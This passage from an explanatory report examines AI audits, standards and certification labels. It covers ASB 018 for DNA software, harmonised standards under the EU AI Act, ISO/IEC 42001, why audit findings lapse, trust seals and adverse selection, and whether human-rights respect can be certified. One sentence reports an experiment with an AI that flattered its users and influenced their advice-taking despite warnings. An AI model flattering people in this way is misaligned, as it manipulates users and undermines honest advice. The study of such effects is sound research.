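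These findings have limits. Only Maryland's report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the others were finished before the standard existed. An official assessor might read the requirements more strictly than Jin and colleagues did. The researchers estimate that about 100 such reports exist, so the five they studied may not be typical. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software, so they have practical knowledge of it and perhaps a professional interest in its faults.

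The permissive reading is still a fair way to test a standard, because a laboratory short of time or money may choose it. Reports written before the standard, or without mentioning it, could comply with it. If existing practice already satisfies a standard, laboratories can start claiming compliance in court without changing what they do.

Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task, the minimum that counts as doing it, and the steps that must come first. ASB 018 could require each laboratory to state its intended casework and acceptable error rates before testing. Laboratories would keep their discretion, since no single error rate would apply to all of them, but outsiders could tell when the software had failed. The researchers also want people other than the standard's users, such as defence lawyers, to help write it, because users naturally prefer flexibility.

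### Harmonised standards in Europe

In Europe, a standard can have much greater legal force. The EU's product laws usually set out essential requirements and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission explained the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard, and a recognised standards organisation drafts it. If the Commission approves the draft, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

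Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for drafting the standards for the AI Act, and they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The Commission's draft request for standards listed ten topics, which largely follow the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The first standard available was EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. A provider that follows it can now benefit from the presumption of conformity for its quality management system. Other standards address whether a particular product is accurate and whether its training data is adequate.

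ANEC, a European consumer organisation that helped write EN 18286, welcomed the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as giving consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". It may do so, since better procedures should on average lead to better products, but the safeguard is indirect because a company can follow every procedure and still release an unfair tool.

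The Commission's review should catch some of the weaknesses of ASB 018. Under its checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests that can demonstrate compliance objectively. A clause that told providers to "consider" bias would probably fail. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems it found was their level of technical detail.

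The Commission also wants harmonised standards to concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A quality management standard does not fit this rule well, because it covers how a company works. But the Act requires a quality management system, so some standard had to cover it.

### Should technical committees settle questions of rights?

Harmonised standards have traditionally dealt with matters such as material strength. Under the AI Act, they also have to reduce risks to fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a September 2025 letter, points out that CEN and CENELEC will therefore have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. In the letter, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry into a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory,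 which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

Critics say that these choices belong to elected lawmakers. Berendt and colleagues quote the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who called standardisation "arguably where the real rulemaking in the AI Act will occur". A provider may comply without following the standard, but it then loses the presumption of conformity and has more to prove, so most will follow the standard. Berendt and colleagues add that neither the European Parliament nor member states can veto a standard. The Commission replies that both can formally object after it publishes the reference to the standard. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference, so neither can veto a standard by objecting.

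The membership of JTC 21 is also in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory says that a few large companies dominate it. The Commission cites a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The questionnaire is weak evidence of balance. An independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients, and outsiders cannot check because the committee does not publish its members' affiliations. A headcount also doesn't show who writes the drafts. The Commission argues that industry should play a central role because it has the expertise and will use the standards. Both points are true, but the experience of ASB 018 suggests that the people who will use a standard are also the most likely to want it to be vague.

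Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts much of this criticism but argues that standards should still deal with rights. Courts apply rights case by case, but engineers need to know what to do before anyone sues. Standards can give them methods for identifying which rights a system may affect and for reducing the harm. They would supplement the law, which an injured person could still rely on. Ho-Dac, who volunteers on France's AI standards committee, also suspects that some companies say standards bodies lack the competence to deal with rights because the companies would rather avoid the subject.

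The disagreement becomes sharper when a committee has to write a specific clause, such as a test for bias in hiring tools. The committee is well placed to specify how to calculate the difference between two groups' error rates, which is technical work. It must then either set the largest acceptable difference or leave that to the provider. If it sets a limit, private experts have decided how much unequal treatment the law will presume acceptable across the EU. If it doesn't, each provider chooses its own limit, as Maryland's laboratory in effect did.

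The most defensible approach is for the committee to specify the measurement and a public authority to set the limit where a single number makes sense. In other cases, the standard could require providers to publish their own limit before testing. The AI Act already lets the Commission issue "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate, although in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

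More openness would help under any division. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts and minutes, which have no legal effect. Anjinho replied in April 2026, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had taken no position on drafts or minutes. The European Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* in November 2026. If the committee published its minutes, people could at least see whether anyone had argued for a stricter limit and who had opposed it.

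### Model, system, organisation or use

Suppose a vendor builds a hiring tool on another company's language model, and an employer uses the tool to choose warehouse staff. An auditor could examine the arrangement at four levels.

| What the auditor examines | A possible finding | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | It gives the same answers when only the names in a set of questions change | How the model behaves with the vendor's instructions and scoring rules |
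| The vendor's tool | Selection rates for men and women are similar at the default cutoff | What happens at another cutoff, or with other applicants |
| The vendor's management process | The company has a procedure for testing each release and keeps records of it | Whether any particular release is fair |
| The employer's use | Recruiters follow the instructions and sometimes overrule low scores | How other employers use the same tool |

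A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at the next. A vendor can make an unfair tool from a fair model by telling it to mark down applicants for career breaks. Recruiters can also make hiring unfair while using a fair tool, for example if they overrule its low scores only for people from their own university.

The DNA reports show how an auditor can test one level and draw a conclusion about another. ASB 018 defines the system as the software, with or without its hardware, and leaves out the analyst. New York's 2021 report recorded cases in which the software missed a true contributor, but said that a trained analyst would notice the odd result and correct it. The laboratory had not tested whether analysts do this. It used tests of the software to draw a conclusion about the software and its users together.

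### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system: the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which it governs its AI. A certificate means that a certifier found the system in line with the standard, within a stated scope that may be the whole organisation or one department. It does not mean that any of the organisation's products is accurate, safe or fair.

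Suppose a vendor with three hiring tools applies for a certificate. The certifier reads the vendor's rules on bias testing, interviews staff and checks the records for the first two tools. The rules let a manager release a tool without a bias test if the manager records a reason and accepts the risk, and a manager did this for the third tool. Because the vendor followed its own rules, the certifier may well approve its management system. The vendor can then truthfully advertise its certificate alongside the third tool, even though nobody has measured that tool's selection rates.

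TÜV Rheinland's inspections of PIP, the breast implant maker, had the same gap. They covered the company's quality system but did not test any implants.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not show that a company meets the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. The Commission examined the standard for that purpose and ruled it unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which may include a threat to the company's own aims, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A vendor that fears a lawsuit over its hiring tool could reduce its risk in ISO's sense by buying insurance, but this would not make the tool less likely to harm applicants or make the harm less severe.

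The certificate still gives an employer buying from a certified vendor some reason to expect that somebody is responsible for AI risks, that records exist, and that an outsider has looked at them. The employer should then ask for the test results of the tool it is buying.

### Why findings expire

An accurate finding about a hiring tool can become false without anyone making a mistake, most obviously because the tool is updated. Suppose a vendor changes its tool every month, and each update has an independent 5 per cent chance of pushing some group's impact ratio below 0.8. After 11 updates, the chance of at least one such drop is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43 per cent. A yearly audit could miss the drop for months. Even if the vendor changes nothing, the developer of the underlying language model can replace that model with a newer version.

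Auditors sometimes apply an old finding to a new version. Palm Beach's laboratory did not separately test the precision of STRmix version 2.6.2. The laboratory suggested in its report that its earlier tests of version 2.4, together with its tests of sensitivity and specificity, were enough. That may be reasonable if the update did not change the relevant calculations, but a reader would need evidence of that.

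Changing the cutoff can change the impact ratio even if the software stays the same. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation below group A's. A cutoff that selects half of group A selects 40 per cent of group B, so group B's impact ratio is 0.80. If the employer raises the cutoff until it selects only 10 per cent of group A, it selects 6.3 per cent of group B, and the ratio falls to 0.63. The original audit was correct, but its ratio does not apply to applicants assessed with the new cutoff.

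New users can have a similar effect. Suppose a tool recommends 80 per cent of suitable applicants and 20 per cent of unsuitable ones. At an employer where half the applicants are suitable, 80 per cent of those it recommends are suitable. At another, where only 10 per cent of applicants are suitable, the figure is 31 per cent, because far more of the applicants are unsuitable and the tool still recommends 20 per cent of them. A vendor that advertised the first figure to the second employer would mislead it, even though the tool's error rates are the same at both.

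### When the AI Act requires a new assessment

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change after release that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Certificates from notified bodies also expire, after at most four years for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and five for AI in regulated products. Most hiring tools will not have such a certificate.

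The definition covers updates better than the other two causes. An unplanned update that makes a hiring tool less accurate could well count as a substantial change. But if the provider's first assessment allowed for a range of cutoffs, an employer can move within that range without triggering a new assessment. A new employer with different applicants doesn't trigger one either, as long as the purpose is still recruitment. The provider may notice a problem through the monitoring it must do after release. But it also makes the initial judgement about whether its own change was substantial, and it has a financial reason to decide that it wasn't, because a new assessment costs money.

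An auditor can make a finding's limits clearer by stating the conditions under which it holds. The auditor might report that the women's impact ratio was 0.92 for version 4.2 of a tool, at a cutoff of 50, among applicants for warehouse jobs in 2026. The auditor would add that the finding lapses if the vendor changes the model, the employer raises the cutoff above 60, or the tool screens applicants for another kind of job. Someone must then check whether those conditions still hold. The vendor knows about updates and the employer knows its cutoff, so each would need a duty to report changes.

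Forensic laboratories already do something similar. Their tests can establish an operational range, the kinds of sample for which a laboratory has shown acceptable performance. In *US v. Ortiz* and *US v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded results from DNA software because the samples fell outside the ranges the laboratories had established. These conditions worked because a defendant's lawyer had the motive and opportunity to enforce them. A rejected job applicant usually has no hearing and does not know which version or cutoff the employer used, so the conditions would need to be public or a regulator would have to enforce them.

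Validity conditions could also become a formality. Vendors would prefer auditors who wrote them so broadly that no ordinary change would invalidate the finding. If the conditions were very narrow, findings would lapse every few weeks, and employers might start to ignore the notices. The conditions should depend on what the auditor tested. If the auditor measured selection rates at cutoffs of 40, 50 and 60, a range from 40 to 60 is reasonable, but a range from 20 to 90 goes beyond the evidence.

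### The case for certifying the process

The best argument for process certification is that test results can quickly become outdated. A result applies to the version tested, which the vendor may replace the next month. A sound procedure for testing every release also covers future products. The same reasoning supports Illinois's yearly audits of whether frontier developers follow their safety frameworks, because an auditor who checked only the models on sale would miss those still in training.

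Suppose a vendor makes 60 releases a year, six of which have a serious fault. An outside auditor who tests one release at random has a 10 per cent chance of choosing a faulty one. If the vendor tests every release itself and catches 80 per cent of the faults, about one faulty release a year reaches customers. A certifier that persuades the vendor to adopt such a procedure does far more for applicants than an auditor who tests a single release.

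This depends on whether staff follow the procedure and whether its tests are good. If they skip it for half of the releases, between three and four faulty ones get through. The written procedure looks the same whether or not they follow it. A certifier should therefore choose some releases at random, ask for the records of each, and have a few of the products tested independently. This costs more than reading documents, but it gives the certifier evidence about the products as well as the procedure.

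If a system does not exist yet, auditors can assess only the processes used to develop it. Such an assessment is more useful to an employer choosing a supplier for the next five years than to an applicant just rejected by a particular version of a system.

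## Quality labels: what a mark tells the people who see it

A careful audit finding comes with many conditions. A label reduces the finding to a mark that people can take in at a glance, so it leaves out most of those conditions.

A pass/fail seal shows only that the product met the scheme's requirements. The CE marking and the "Warden Assured" mark on Whippy's AI recruiter both work this way. A missing seal is harder to interpret. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) points out that the product may have failed its audit or never been audited.

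A graded label ranks products on a scale, as EU energy labels do for fridges. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners prototype labels for image-recognition models, covering the quality of the predictions and the resources needed to make them. One practitioner compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine. The practitioners liked the simplicity, though some misunderstood parts of the labels, and they disagreed about whether companies should be allowed to label their own products. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, so the participants were probably sympathetic to the work.

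Grades let buyers compare products, but somebody has to decide what goes into them. If a hiring tool earns an A for security and an E for equal treatment, an overall C hides the E. Separate grades would show it, but a vendor with an E is unlikely to display the label unless the law requires it.

A fact panel gives figures without a verdict, like the nutrition table on a packet of food. The summaries that New York employers must publish are similar. A panel preserves the most information, but it is little use to a reader who doesn't know whether an impact ratio of 0.6 is good or bad.

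### A Swiss trust label

The Digital Trust Label, from the non-profit Swiss Digital Initiative foundation, is a pass/fail seal for digital services such as chatbots. Scharowski and colleagues describe how it worked in 2023. A company applied voluntarily, and outside auditors checked its service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. A separate committee of auditing experts then reviewed the auditors' report. The company had to fix any failures before it received the label. The label lasted three years, with two audits in that time.

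This procedure is fairly demanding, but the label doesn't measure how often an AI system is right. One of its reliability criteria, for example, concerns keeping the service running. A hiring tool could be secure, private and always available but still bad at identifying suitable applicants.

Adra-e's *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023), from an EU-funded project, notes that 14 member states, including France, Ireland and the Netherlands, advocated more self-certification. The report argues that self-certification could show people "which applications to trust". But the company that profits from the label would also decide whether to award it, as with internal control under the AI Act.

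### When a label is informative

In a hypothetical market of 1,000 hiring tools, 700 are sound. A certifier examines them all and passes 95 per cent of the sound ones, or 665. If it also passes 60 per cent of the 300 unsound tools, another 180 get the label. A buyer who sees the label can then be 79 per cent confident that the tool is sound, compared with 70 per cent before. If the certifier passes only 10 per cent of the unsound tools, or 30, the buyer can be 96 per cent confident.

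Both certifiers treat sound tools in the same way, so the whole difference comes from how many unsound ones they let through. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the general relationship:

odds with the label = odds before × (share of sound tools that have the label ÷ share of unsound tools that have it)

Before a buyer sees a label, the odds that a tool is sound are 700 to 300, or 2.33. The lenient certifier labels 95% of sound tools and 60% of unsound ones, so its label multiplies those odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or 1.58. The strict certifier's label multiplies them by 9.5. A label that sound and unsound tools are equally likely to have doesn't change the odds, and one that unsound tools are more likely to have lowers them, so a buyer who sees it should be more suspicious of the tool.

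That can happen when certification is voluntary. Suppose the makers of only 20 per cent of the sound tools apply, because their customers already trust them, but the makers of 60 per cent of the unsound tools do. The lenient certifier now labels 133 sound tools and 108 unsound ones, so only 55 per cent of labelled tools are sound, compared with 75 per cent of unlabelled tools. The strict certifier labels 133 sound tools and 18 unsound ones, so its label still raises a buyer's confidence, to 88 per cent.

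Economists call this adverse selection, which means that an offer mainly attracts the people the offerer least wants. With the lenient certifier, the label becomes misleading once makers of unsound tools are more than 1.58 times as likely to apply as makers of sound ones. With the strict certifier, the threshold is 9.5 times.

### Trust seals on the web

Adverse selection affected at least one well-known seal in the 2000s. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) studied two privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors, one from TRUSTe and one from BBBOnLine, which was linked to the Better Business Bureau.

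Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically, to find out which sites deserved trust. Its software gave every web form a different email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs each site offered on separate virtual computers and checked for spyware. Edelman compared the results with the certifiers' membership lists for about half a million of the most popular sites.

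| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The association was weaker but still statistically significant among sites with sign-up forms or downloads. This suggests the difference doesn't arise only because certified sites tend to be more complex and so have more ways to fail an automated test.

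Edelman concludes that BBBOnLine's seal had some positive value, but the evidence is thin. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. If its sites had been no better than the rest, the number would have been about seven, and that difference could be due to chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, BBBOnLine's were estimated to be less trustworthy than the others, though this difference was not statistically significant either. The contrast with TRUSTe is clearer, since at TRUSTe's rate about 16 of the 287 would have been untrustworthy.

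TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. Its rules did not limit how much email a site could send. A tester who gave an email address to Maxmoolah.com, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, received 485 emails in a week.

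BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did, and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. This made it slow, and it had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman was writing. It later closed the programme to new applicants. The two schemes charged similar maximum fees, $7,000 to $8,000 a year, so TRUSTe could certify more sites with less work on each.

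If a seal is a bad sign, people should eventually learn to ignore it, and sites should stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that some users learn slowly and others never do. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies that hoped to avoid government regulation, and their good name made the seal valuable to worse companies. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, judging by how the sites behaved later. By January 2006 it had 1,554 members, and 3.4 per cent were untrustworthy. The share in the table is higher because it covers only members among the most popular sites.

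TRUSTe (2006) rejected these findings when an earlier version of the study appeared. It called its process rigorous, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every site it certified had to make changes first. These claims are compatible with Edelman's result, since certification may have improved every site but left certified sites worse than average because worse sites had applied.

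TRUSTe could also object that its seal covered privacy, while SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that users treated the seals as a general sign of good business practice. If so, even an accurate privacy seal could mislead them about things the certifier had never checked.

### How people respond to AI labels

Scharowski and colleagues studied how the public responds to the Digital Trust Label when it is applied to AI. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each survey respondent chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or lending) and one low-stakes use (recommending music, planning routes or comparing prices). Respondents then rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, read about the label, and rated the same uses again as if the AI had earned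 the label.

The label raised average trust from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose from 53 to 61 for high-stakes uses and from 72 to 76 for low-stakes ones. Both increases were larger for high-stakes uses, but people still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one.

These increases may be exaggerated. People who rate something, read about a label and then rate it again can easily guess what the researchers expect. The label's owner also contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey, although the researchers say they worked independently.

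Only 55 per cent of those surveyed agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. Some interviewees wanted to know how accurate the system was, and warned that a label without this information could encourage "blind trust". Others expected a confusing number of competing labels, as with organic food. Eleven of the 12 interviewees said the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said so of "fair user interaction". A job applicant would probably most want a label to guarantee fairness, which was the part of this label that people were most likely to misread.

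Later experiments avoided the before-and-after problem by showing the label to some people and not to others. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) invented a "trustworthy AI" label and several AI systems, including a hiring tool. In the largest of their three experiments, with 846 people mostly in the UK, the label raised trust in a system's competence from 4.3 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, they found about the same effect for high and low stakes.

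The label also raised a second measure of trust, from 3.8 to 4.7. This measure used statements about the system's integrity and goodwill, such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". No audit of hiring software tests whether the software cares about people's well-being, so these participants inferred more from the label than an audit could have established.

In another of the experiments, a label listing seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust in the hiring tool's competence by about half a point more than a plain label did. The list included no test results. A certifier could therefore raise trust by redesigning its label, without checking anything more carefully.

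Other researchers have found little or no effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing an inheritance of €100,000. Some had an automated adviser with a certificate from the German certifier TÜV, and others had one without a certificate. The two groups reported similar trust and invested similar amounts, on average about €54,000 and €52,000. A third group had an adviser that came with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. They trusted it no more, although they felt they understood it better than people with the uncertified adviser felt they understood theirs.

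One likely reason is that the researchers told people the TÜV certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. If such a caveat removes most of a label's effect, companies have a strong incentive to leave it out. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. But a familiar name is a poor guide to how carefully an organisation has examined an AI system. TÜV's AI laboratory, for example, was not yet certifying AI when Tausch and colleagues used its name.

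People may also change their opinion of a system once they have used it. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of an experiment with 644 people, reports that certification at first raised trust and made people slightly less vigilant. After they had used the system, its reliability mattered much more than the certificate.

A related weakness of warning labels is that they can change people's opinion of a system without doing much to reduce its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people interacted with an AI that flattered its users. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered people's trust but did little to make them less susceptible to the AI's advice.

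### Rewarding good makers

Supporters of labels hope they will let careful companies prove their quality and win customers for it. The World Economic Forum (2025) expects certification to turn medical AI into products that "regulators can approve and patients can rely on". Economic theory supports this hope if a label is harder to earn for a bad product than for a good one. A strict certifier makes it harder by requiring the maker of an unsound tool to repair it before it can pass.

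A popular label also puts pressure on companies that don't have it. In the experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, participants who had seen a labelled system were less inclined to use an unlabelled one and rated its competence at 3.9, compared with 4.2 among people who had seen no label. The effect may be weaker in ordinary life, because the researchers told participants that the second system had no label, which a vendor is unlikely to mention.

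This pressure is useful if the label is strict, but with a lenient label, customers punish sound companies that saw no need to apply and small ones that couldn't afford to. The participants trusted the label without any way of knowing how many bad systems the invented certifier would have passed, so vendors have a reason to shop around for a lenient certifier, as they can for a lenient auditor.

The checking behind even a strict label can become lenient as demand grows. *Verified, not generated* (2026) examines "expert-verified" labels on AI-written study materials at a university, where students trusted the label because they knew the person who did the checking. It warns that such a label can remain in use after careful checking has stopped, if the amount of material grows faster than the time available to check it. It recommends keeping a record of what was checked, by whom and when. For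 a hiring tool, the label could link to a public page that shows this record and identifies the version examined.

Certifiers could also publish how many applicants they refuse, as TRUSTe did, but that figure is hard to interpret. A certifier may refuse few applicants because it is lenient, or because bad companies know they would fail and don't apply. It would be better for a regulator to submit products with known faults and publish how many each certifier passes. The label's value depends mostly on the share of unsound products that get through, and this test would measure that directly.

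Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for negligent mistakes and having regulators publish the complaints about certified companies. Liability would considerably change the incentives of a certifier like TRUSTe, which earned a fee for each site it certified and told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications. But certifiers would charge more or refuse difficult cases, so fewer good products would have a label.

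The case for labels therefore supports only strict ones. A lenient label can do more harm than no label, because it makes people less careful and sends customers to the companies that most needed a label to attract them.

### Buyers and people who cannot choose

An employer choosing a hiring tool can use labels to compare products. It can also ask for the audit report, negotiate a trial, and cancel the contract if the tool works poorly. For this buyer, a label is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, as long as someone reads the audit reports before signing.

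An applicant has none of these options. She can't choose a different tool, and she may not know that the employer uses one. Experiments on labels tend not to account for this. Scharowski and colleagues asked people how willing they would be to "use" an AI that screens job applications, and de Almeida and colleagues asked whether they would use systems like MyJob in future. But the employer uses such a system, while the applicant only decides whether to apply, and many people need work too much to pass up a vacancy because of the software.

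The applicant is also harmed if the employer trusts the label too much. A recruiter who believes that a tool is "certified for unbiased hiring" may be less likely to question a low score. The employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done, so a tool that turns away good applicants can seem reliable for years.

Applicants might still benefit from a label if it leads employers to choose better tools. But on a job advertisement, its main effect may be to reassure people who have good reason to ask questions. The employer could instead state what the tool assesses, link to the audit of the version it uses, and name a person who can review a rejection.

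## Whether an outside assessor can certify respect for human rights

Even a strict label that everyone reads correctly shows only that a system met the label's criterion. Treating the label as proof that a right was respected also assumes that meeting the criterion amounts to respecting the right. Courts do not judge this by a system's test results alone, but also consider who used the system, on whom, for what purpose and with what justification.

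### How the law judges an interference

A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions. Most of the rights that AI systems affect, including privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly, do allow them. A government that interferes with one of these must justify itself to the European Court of Human Rights on four points:

- A law must permit the interference, and people must be able to foresee from it how the authorities may act.
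- The interference must serve a legitimate aim, such as public safety or the protection of other people's rights.
- It must be necessary, so a government that could achieve the aim about as well by less intrusive means should use those means.
- It must be proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the harm to the people affected.

People also have a right to an effective remedy, so someone independent must be able to examine their complaint and remedy any violation. A government must meet all of these requirements, and doing very well on one does not make up for failing another.

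In EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and employers can rarely justify it. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For example, a hiring tool that marks down people who cannot work at night may disadvantage mothers. A hospital recruiting night nurses could probably justify that, but an insurer recruiting daytime clerks could not, even if the tool's impact ratio were the same in both cases.

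Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company should look for harm that its business causes or contributes to, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked, and report on it. It should also consult the people it may affect and help to repair any harm it has caused. The principles call this due diligence. They are not binding law, though some countries have written parts of them into statutes. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) traces the AI Act's rights assessments to the principles. Due diligence is a continuing duty, so a company cannot complete it by passing a single assessment.

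### A perfectly fair system at a peaceful protest

A face recognition system might correctly identify 99.9 per cent of people in every group, including every combination of sex, race, age and disability. If the police used it on a peaceful march of 10,000 people against a new law, they would get the names of all but about ten marchers.

A bias auditor would have nothing to criticise in the police's use of the system to identify everyone at a demonstration, but a court would ask whether any law allows it and what aim a list of peaceful marchers serves. If officers feared violence from a few known people, the court would ask whether they could have looked for only those people. It would also ask how many marchers will stay at home next time, and whether any of them can get their names removed from the list.

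In this case, greater accuracy increases the harm, because a system that recognised only 60 per cent of faces would have left 4,000 marchers anonymous.

The European Court of Human Rights decided a similar case, *Glukhin v Russia*, in 2023. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The police used face recognition to identify and find him, and a court fined him. The software had identified the right man, but the European Court still found violations of his rights to privacy and free expression.

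Context can also count in the police's favour. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal heard the case of a Cardiff man whose face police cameras had probably scanned twice, once at a protest outside an arms fair. The court ruled the scanning unlawful because the rules left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for, but it accepted that the intrusion on the man was proportionate. It also held that the police should have done more to find out whether the software was biased. An audit could have helped them do that, but it could not have supplied the missing limits on officers' discretion.

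*European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025) lists live remote identification among the practices that the AI Act now prohibits under certain conditions. The police may still use it for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child. They could use the same software, with the same audit report, to search for the child or for a purpose outside these exceptions, but only the search would have a good chance of being lawful.

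### The argument that nobody can certify it

The protest example supports a general argument that respect for human rights is the wrong kind of thing to certify. It has four premises.

The first argument is that whether a system respects rights depends on the particular use, while certifiers examine products. The best reply is that they could certify uses instead. A certificate could name one police force, one railway station, one list of wanted people and one month, and lapse if any of these changed. This would work for stable uses, such as a benefits office that screens the same kind of application every day, but badly for protests, which often happen at short notice and differ in size, mood and purpose.

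The next premise is that somebody has to weigh interests that have no common unit. Nobody can calculate how many assaults a system must prevent to justify making one person too frightened to demonstrate. Defenders of certification can answer that research ethics committees weigh the risks to patients against the value of a drug trial, and most people accept their decisions. Assessors can also establish the facts needed for the weighing, such as how many arrests a system led to and whether the police tried anything else first.

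A structured method can make the weighing more consistent. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes one for EU-funded researchers. It rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights, so a poor result for one right stays visible. Somebody still has to decide how much harm is acceptable. The law or an institution has authorized an ethics committee to do so, and the committee usually includes members of the public, while a certifier hired by the vendor has no such authority and no public members.

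The third premise is that decisions about rights belong to courts and public bodies, an objection that critics also make to standards committees. But lawyers give opinions on rights every day without taking over the work of judges. Court judgments also come late, almost four years after the arrest in Glukhin's case, and most people in his position never sue. An opinion given before the system goes into use could prevent harm that a judgment can only compensate for. This reply holds only if the certificate remains an opinion and does not create a legal presumption in the company's favour, like the one in an early draft of California's SB 813.

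The fourth premise is that nobody can judge a system's effect on rights without involving the people it affects. A benefits claimant may know that an unannounced home visit frightens her children, or that a missing document usually means an office lost it. This is a reason to involve claimants in an assessment, which an assessor can do by interviewing them. But claimants lack power. Even an assessor who listens carefully to them may work for the office that screens them, and can ignore their advice.

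These replies support narrow statements, especially about procedure, but not a certificate that simply declares a product "human rights compliant". An outsider can check whether an organisation identified a legal basis, assessed the risks before using the system, consulted people, and answered complaints. Some of these checks can be demanding. For example, an auditor could submit test complaints, as New York's Comptroller did by calling the city's telephone line, or ask what changed after a consultation.

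Failure is also easier to certify than success, because a use has to satisfy every legal requirement. An assessor who finds that people have no way to complain has found a serious problem, whatever the answers to the harder questions. If the complaints desk works well, the assessor still has to check the other requirements.

### Rights assessments under the AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act turns some of these procedural duties into law. From December 2027, it will require certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using them. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* shows that the duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A town hall that uses a hiring tool will have to do the assessment, but most private employers with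 the same tool will not. AI that manages critical infrastructure is exempt.

The assessment must cover the points in the left-hand column below. The other columns suggest how far an outsider could check them.

| What the deployer must describe | What an outsider could verify | What would remain a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| How, for how long and how often it will use the system | Whether the system's logs match the description | Whether to use the system for this purpose at all |
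| The groups its use is likely to affect | Whether the deployer overlooked a group that appears in its own records | How indirect an effect has to be before it no longer counts |
| The specific risks of harm to those groups | Whether the deployer took account of the provider's information and past complaints | How much risk is acceptable |
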